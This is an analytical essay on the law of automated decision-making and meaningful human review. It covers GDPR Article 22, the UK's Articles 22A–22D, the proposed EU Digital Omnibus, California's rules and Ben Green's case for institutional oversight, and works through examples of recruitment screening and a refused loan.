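The AP's draft cites Article 14 to clarify that human intervention is meant to protect against the harmful effects of algorithmic decisions. The article requires that people be able to step in, which a recruiter can do if the software lets her open any file and change any ranking. It does not require anyone to review each applicant. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The legislators wrote no similar rule for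 recruitment. An employer may therefore comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

The reference to automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system despite a warning.

### Two thousand applicants and two recruiters

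Suppose a retailer that hires in both Britain and the Netherlands advertises 20 trainee posts and receives 2,000 applications. A tool scores each applicant's written answers and ranks all the applicants. Two recruiters read the answers and CVs in the first 100 applications and invite 40 people to interview. The software then sends everyone else a rejection. The retailer's privacy notice states that "our recruiters make all hiring decisions".

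| Test | Applicants 1 to 100 | Applicants 101 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the decision takes effect (ICO) | Yes | No |
| Power to alter the decision (ICO) | Yes, if the recruiters may turn down a top-ranked applicant | On paper, since they could open any file |
| Training (ICO) | Depends on the recruiters | Makes no difference, as they see none of these files |
| Attention to the relevant factors in every case (ICO) | Yes, if they read the answers properly | No |
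| Factors beyond the algorithm's inputs (AP) | Yes, because they read the CVs | No |
| Ability to understand, disregard and reverse the output (Article 14) | Probably | Probably, for the same tool and the same recruiters |

Nobody reviewed the other 1,900 applicants, so the ranking alone decided their applications, however carefully the recruiters read the first 100 files. The last row shows that Article 14 would make little difference, because its requirements concern the tool and the people in charge of it, which are the same for applicant 12 and applicant 1,200.

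When the retailer's recruiters chose to stop at 100, they were not deciding about the 1,900, because they did not yet know who would be in which group. The same was true of the lender's credit committee when it set its cutoff. The recruiters could have opened any file, but that does not change the conclusion. On the ICO's reasoning, a manager who only glances at a red candidate's file has not reviewed it, so a recruiter who never opens the file has not reviewed it either.

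A better defence is that employers have always stopped reading once they had enough good candidates. If the recruiters had read the first 100 applications in order of arrival, the other 1,900 people would have received no more attention, and there would have been no automated decision. It does seem odd for the law to be stricter with the retailer for using a more relevant criterion. But unlike arrival order, the ranking evaluates each person and puts the same kinds of people at the bottom every time, possibly at every other employer that uses the tool. Article 22 was written to address that kind of treatment, although an applicant turned away unread may not see why the difference matters.

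The arrangement also limits which mistakes the recruiters can correct. They can reject a weak applicant whom the tool ranked too high, but they cannot advance a good one it ranked 600th. Review on request has the opposite flaw, since it leaves errors in an applicant's favour uncorrected. Using both would cover more errors than either alone, if enough rejected applicants knew they could request a review.

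The retailer could have the recruiters read every application. At five minutes each, 2,000 applications would take about 167 hours, or a little over two working weeks per recruiter, compared with half a day each for the top 100. That is a lot of time to spend on filling 20 trainee posts, but it is possible. Even then, five minutes per application would not guarantee a meaningful review, particularly at the end of the week, when recruiters may be tired.

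The employer could instead admit that the software rejects most applicants and apply the safeguards. In Britain it would have to give each of the 1,900 an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. If 5% challenged it and each review took 20 minutes, the recruiters would need about 32 hours in total. This would take much less time than reading every application, and the employer would be more honest about the process than it is in its privacy notice.

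In the Netherlands the retailer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Working Party's allowance for employers with tens of thousands of applications would hardly cover this retailer, whose two recruiters could read every file in just over two weeks. Consent is not a promising alternative, because the ICO considers it unlikely to be an appropriate basis for processing personal information in most recruitment, and an applicant who wants the job cannot easily refuse.

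A third possibility is for the retailer to review a random 100 of the 1,900 low-ranked files. The ICO would call this a spot check, and the other 1,800 rejections would still be automated. But the retailer could estimate how many good applicants the tool had ranked too low, which it cannot do from the top of the list. If six of the 100 were good enough to interview, the best estimate for all 1,900 would be 114 people, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 240. The retailer would then have good reason to change the tool, or at least to move the cutoff.

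### Records that would show a real review

The ICO writes that organisations "should" record how a human was involved in each decision, but does not prescribe what the record contains. Four kinds of record would help distinguish the retailer's reviews of the top 100 from its treatment of everyone else.

**Time per case.** The system should log when a recruiter opened each application, which parts she looked at and when she decided. An average would mislead. If the recruiters spent six minutes on each of the first 100 applications and none on the rest, the average over 2,000 applicants would be 18 seconds, even though no application was reviewed for 18 seconds. The log is better evidence that no review took place than that one did, since a recruiter may have left a file open without reading it.

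The employer should ask the recruiter for a reason for each decision, whether it follows the ranking or departs from it. Otherwise agreeing with the ranking becomes the easier choice, as it was for the Polish counsellors. One sentence about each applicant is enough if it refers to something specific, such as a gap in the CV that the covering letter explains, and doesn't merely repeat the score.

The retailer needs to count overrides separately for different parts of the ranking. Its recruiters turned down 60 of the 100 top-ranked applicants, which an annual report could present as a 60% override rate. But the tool never recommended inviting all 100, so it is unclear whether those rejections were overrides. It is more revealing that the recruiters moved up no one ranked below 100.

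**Outcomes of challenges.** The ICO wants organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews that people request, since frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. If 40 of the rejected applicants complain and the retailer reverses ten of the decisions, it should not conclude that a quarter of all 1,900 rejections were wrong, because people with a strong case may be more likely to complain. An absence of complaints would not prove that the tool was accurate either, because with a privacy notice like the retailer's, few applicants would realise that there was an automated decision to challenge.

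These records are also a way of monitoring staff. If managers use them to rank recruiters by speed, they will discourage the careful reading that the records are supposed to prove. The employer could give the logs to an auditor or its data protection officer and keep them out of performance reviews, though it would then need another way to deal with a recruiter who does not read the applications.

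The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced on 11 November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would concern automated decision-making in recruitment. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers that use candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The topic is well chosen because the right to an explanation depends on whether the decision was automated. If a Dutch applicant ranked 1,400th asked the retailer how it had reached its decision, she would be told that a recruiter had made it. She would need the log to show otherwise, and an authority can demand it much more easily than she can.

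## Proposals to replace or relax the reviewer requirement

Better logs and stricter tests are worthwhile only if human review can be fixed. Ben Green, who ran several of the experiments on risk scores, doubts that it can, and wants public agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. British lawmakers have instead relaxed the reviewer requirement, letting organisations automate most decisions as long as people can challenge the results. The European Commission has proposed relaxing it too, but by less.

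### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Green's 2022 survey uses "human oversight" in a narrow sense, for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Of the 41 documents, 23 are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Most of these also let people ask for human intervention afterwards.
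- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". They include the Working Party's guidance and a Washington State law on facial recognition.

Green argues that none of the three approaches is likely to protect people. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most controversial public systems, because an official already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding nominal review. Giving officials discretion often makes matters worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

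The policies on meaningful involvement generally expect a reviewer to have the authority to disagree, to understand the system and to weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree, but explanations have mostly failed to help people spot errors, and automation bias can persist after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Green also sees a mismatch in asking staff to find the mistakes of software that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. Finding those mistakes is harder than making the prediction themselves.

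Green's other main finding is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, it relied on their discretion to limit the score's influence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise all the worries about error and bias that the court wanted to avoid.

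The same reasoning applies to overrides. If an agency trusts its software so little that it wants staff to reject the output regularly, Green thinks it should improve the software or stop using it. This is good advice when the model is inaccurate, but it is less helpful to the woman who applied for the €8,000 loan, because even a much better model would refuse her if her file contained someone else's unpaid telephone bill.

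Green is also sceptical of human intervention after the decision, partly because few people have the knowledge or means to ask for it, and partly because reviewers are bad at judging predictions. The second reason is weaker in the case of the loan applicant, because a loan officer who learns that the bill is not the applicant's only has to correct a fact rather than judge a prediction.

### Blame without power

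The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her 2019 article of that name, the human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a valve the command to close, but not whether it had. The valve had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who misread the situation. Another case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

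Green describes a similar reaction to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the software. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

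In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls a process "quasi-automation" if people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, and finds examples in self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Laws tend to regulate either the machine's decision or the human's. A rubber-stamped decision can fit neither kind of law, because the rules on automated decisions do not apply and the person who formally decided had little choice.

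Wagner proposes criteria for telling real agency from quasi-automation, including the reviewer's time, qualifications, access to information and authority, and the liability a reviewer risks by departing from the system's recommendation. If the loan officer approves the applicant who scored 585 and she defaults, the bank can see who approved the loan, but it will probably never find out if the officer refuses a good borrower. So even an officer who has nothing against the applicant has a good reason to follow the score.

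Elish and Wagner chose cases that illustrate the problem, so their work does not show how common it is. Several of the European cases do not fit the pattern well. The Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits, and the fine for automated deactivations went to Uber, not to its Risk team. Data protection law puts the main duties on organisations, which makes it harder for them to blame a reviewer when they answer to a regulator, though they can still blame her internally.

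### Justify the system, then seek approval

Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", moves the scrutiny to when an agency decides whether to adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to publish a written justification. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm, and Green cites calls to ban police facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

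If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, software should do most or all of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

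An agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test the combination before using it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by experiments with the staff who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the system's use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the 41 policies required testing people and algorithms together before deployment.

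The public or an elected body must then approve the justification. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting. Federal agencies could use the existing US procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

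The Dutch system SyRI shows why both stages are necessary. It had a kind of democratic approval because it rested on a statute, but the statute did not require the government to disclose the model or prove that it worked. Green's scheme would have required evidence and a transparent model before any vote. Voters may still knowingly approve a system that harms an unpopular minority, so approval could not replace courts and fundamental rights.

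The scheme would also be expensive. A small municipality cannot easily run experiments with its own caseworkers, and results from another town may not transfer if the staff have different workloads. Agencies could lower the cost by sharing tests, but Green believes that people's responses to algorithms depend on local details, which would limit how far agencies could rely on shared results.

### Repairing the reviewer's job

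In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree with much of this diagnosis but want better rules for human involvement. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In this trap, lawmakers notice something a machine does badly and add a person to do it, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both.

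"Humans in the Loop" recommends first deciding what role the person should serve. It distinguishes nine roles, which include correcting errors, stepping in when the system breaks down, giving reasons, respecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. Different roles require different arrangements. A loan officer who is there to correct errors needs the original documents and time to read them, while one who is there to give the applicant a hearing needs to talk to the applicant. If the bank only wants someone to hold responsible, the officer's signature is enough, and a rule that doesn't specify the role lets the bank choose this arrangement.

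Crootof, Kaminski and Price propose that lawmakers regulate the person, software and workplace as a whole. They draw on fields that have long done this, such as railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where designers study how operators actually behave and adapt the equipment and procedures to them. The control room at Three Mile Island shows the danger of not doing so. It lacked a light showing a valve's real position, which would have helped the operators more than an instruction to be careful.

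In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues define four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A loan officer would meet these conditions if she could approve an applicant with a score of 585, could find out about the telephone bill, was alert enough to act on what she found, and cared more about getting the decision right than about clearing her queue.

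According to Sterz and colleagues, these conditions, apart from the right intentions, are also the conditions for holding someone morally responsible. This offers a test for moral crumple zones. If blaming the officer for a wrong refusal would be unfair because she could not have known or done better, she was not an effective reviewer, and the bank cannot count on her as a safeguard.

Neither work shows that redesigning the reviewer's job would satisfy Green. Sterz and colleagues give a philosophical account and do not test it on reviewers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price rely on legal cases and on industries where a failure is usually obvious, whereas a wrongly refused borrower leaves without the error becoming apparent. Green accepts that design can improve oversight somewhat and calls the upper limit an open empirical question. The disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof.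 Green would presume that human oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, which seems right for a new system. It is harder to justify removing experienced reviewers like those in Allegheny County, who had already shown that they could catch some serious errors.

### The British rule since February 2026

The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

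Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. Heavy reliance on profiling presumably counts against meaningful involvement, though the article does not specify this. For example, if a loan officer refuses everyone who scores below 600, the profile determines nearly all of her decision and her sign-off adds little.

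The duty resembles the SCHUFA test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, but that test determines whether the agency's scoring is itself a decision. Under Article 22A, profiling is one factor, with no fixed weight, in judging the human's role in a decision. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

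Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only if the person gives explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars solely automated significant decisions if the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. Organisations no longer need one of the old exceptions for most other decisions.

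Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to any solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, including those that a statute authorises.

Article 22D lets a minister make regulations that change how the rule works. They can specify which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant. They can also add safeguards or declare certain measures inadequate, but they cannot amend Article 22C. Parliament has to approve the regulations, though it normally cannot amend them. A regulation could quickly close a loophole, for example by stating that confirming a score without opening the file does not count as meaningful involvement, but it could also open one.

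The same Act sets other standards for the police and the intelligence services. A police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect therefore gets a review without having to ask for one, unlike a borrower who is refused a loan. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision doesn't count if an officer could have intervened but never did.

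A reasonable argument for the British approach is that prohibiting automated decisions encourages nominal human review, while a lender that may automate openly has less reason to pretend that a person is involved. It still has some reason to do so, because claiming meaningful human involvement also lets it avoid the duties in Article 22C. But informing people and reviewing the cases they contest costs much less than reading every file, so an honest lender gives up less than it would under a prohibition.

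The approach depends on people learning of the decision and objecting to it. Binns objects that review on request favours the better-off and leaves errors in people's favour uncorrected. Both objections therefore now apply to many more decisions.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that it was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's version of Article 22 drops the phrase "right not to be subject to" an automated decision. It instead allows such a decision to be solely automated only on one of the same three grounds as today.

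The new opening sentence would therefore change less than it appears to. The more important change is to the contract ground, under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary", a refused applicant can argue that the lender should have used a loan officer. The proposal would largely remove that argument.

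Supporters can reply that the old reading makes the exception almost useless. A lender could nearly always hire more staff, so hardly any contract would qualify if the mere possibility of a human decision ruled out automation. The Commission presents the whole package as a clarification. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, said simplification "does not mean deregulation" and would reduce duplication, legal uncertainty and compliance costs.

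European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, disagrees and, in *The Digital Omnibus*, sees the Article 22 proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards. The European consumer organisation BEUC complains more broadly in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* that the package goes far beyond the targeted changes the Commission had promised and would make it harder for consumers to challenge violations.

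Trade unions fear a similar effect at work. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Turki notes that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment. The package also deals with requests for personal data that an organisation considers abusive. Uber drivers used requests for their personal data to find out how the company had treated them. If employers can refuse more requests while Article 22 allows more automation, workers will need to challenge more decisions with less information.

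The member states have already pulled back from part of the plan. In a note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the country chairing the negotiations proposed keeping Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions, based on individual rights. EDRi had welcomed this return to the old structure when an earlier draft emerged. But under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a decision could still count as necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The recital matters more to the loan applicant than the old structure does, because it keeps the Commission's main change in a less binding form.

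Business groups object to this retreat. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, says the reform has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council is trimming the legal text and expanding the recitals, which leaves interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Article 22 is a fair example, because the strict reading of "necessary" came from the Working Party, and its successor would have more freedom to read a recital narrowly than a clear sentence in the article.

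*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies. Accounts of the agreement, including White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focus on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. They give no details on Article 22, so the April note may not reflect the final wording.

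The European Parliament had not settled its position by early December. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy provisions. McGrath hopes for a position in the first quarter of 2027. Duball also quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members involved, who expects the work to run beyond February. Parliament and the governments can begin negotiations only once Parliament has a position, so the existing Article 22 will remain in force until well into 2027 at least.

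### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulator finalised its own rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, they apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, mainly larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. They do not cover public agencies.

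The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if the human involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard for human involvement is more concrete than the British one, and a manager who only glances at a score would not meet it. An earlier, broader draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, so a lender could not have avoided the rules merely by having a competent officer consider the score.

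A business must tell people about the technology before using it and must generally let them opt out. On request, it must also explain the technology's logic and how the business used the output. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are also exempt from the opt-out if the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

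Unlike a British challenge, an opt-out takes effect before anyone suffers harm. But it requires a person to decide whether she trusts the software before she knows the result, and an applicant who has not noticed an error in her file has no particular reason to opt out. Since the business can offer an appeal instead, many people may end up with much the same right as in Britain.

### One refused loan

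The table applies these rules to the woman whose score of 585 fell short of the lender's cutoff of 600, assuming that the lender uses no sensitive data and that no officer looks at her file before the refusal. Green's scheme is for public agencies, so the last row shows how it would work if a financial regulator applied it to lenders.

| Rule | May software refuse her? | When must a person look at her file? |
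|---|---|---|
| EU rule today | Only if an exception applies, and the contract ground is open to dispute because an officer could have decided | Before the refusal if no exception applies; otherwise when she asks |
| Commission's proposal | Yes, if the credit decision is necessary for the contract | When she asks |
| UK rule | Yes, with the Article 22C safeguards | When she asks |
| California | Yes, with an opt-out or a human appeal | When she opts out or appeals |
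| Green's scheme, adapted | Only if the regulator has approved the system | Before the refusal if lending calls for discretion; possibly never if it is mostly prediction and the model has proved reliable |

Other laws complicate two of the rows. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer also took part. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the new rules may not apply to most of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. Federal law separately requires the lender to give the applicant the main reasons for a refusal.

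The Commission's proposal would make the lender's position safer. She would keep the right to a review that she has under today's contract exception, but she could no longer argue that the lender should have had a person decide in the first place. It is less clear how much the change would help a credit agency that calculated the 585, because the agency has no contract with her.

Green's scheme is the strictest with the lender, but it might give the applicant the least personal attention. If the regulator treated lending as a matter of predicting repayment and the model had passed its tests, the scheme alone would not guarantee that anyone opened her file. A regulator would need to add a right to contest factual errors, because even a well-tested model will refuse some people over someone else's debts. The scheme leaves room for this, since Green does not want to abolish human involvement.

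Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a month, 20 of them because the agency has attached another person's debts to their file. If six of the 20 ask for a review and the officer corrects every error, the other 14 remain without a loan and may never learn why. In a test before launch, the lender might instead compare 500 refused applications with the applicants' own documents, find about ten such mix-ups and discover that the agency matches records by name alone. Matching by date of birth as well would prevent most of them. The GDPR's general duty to keep data accurate already points towards such a check, but of the five rules in the table, only Green's would bar the lender from using the software before showing that it was reliable.
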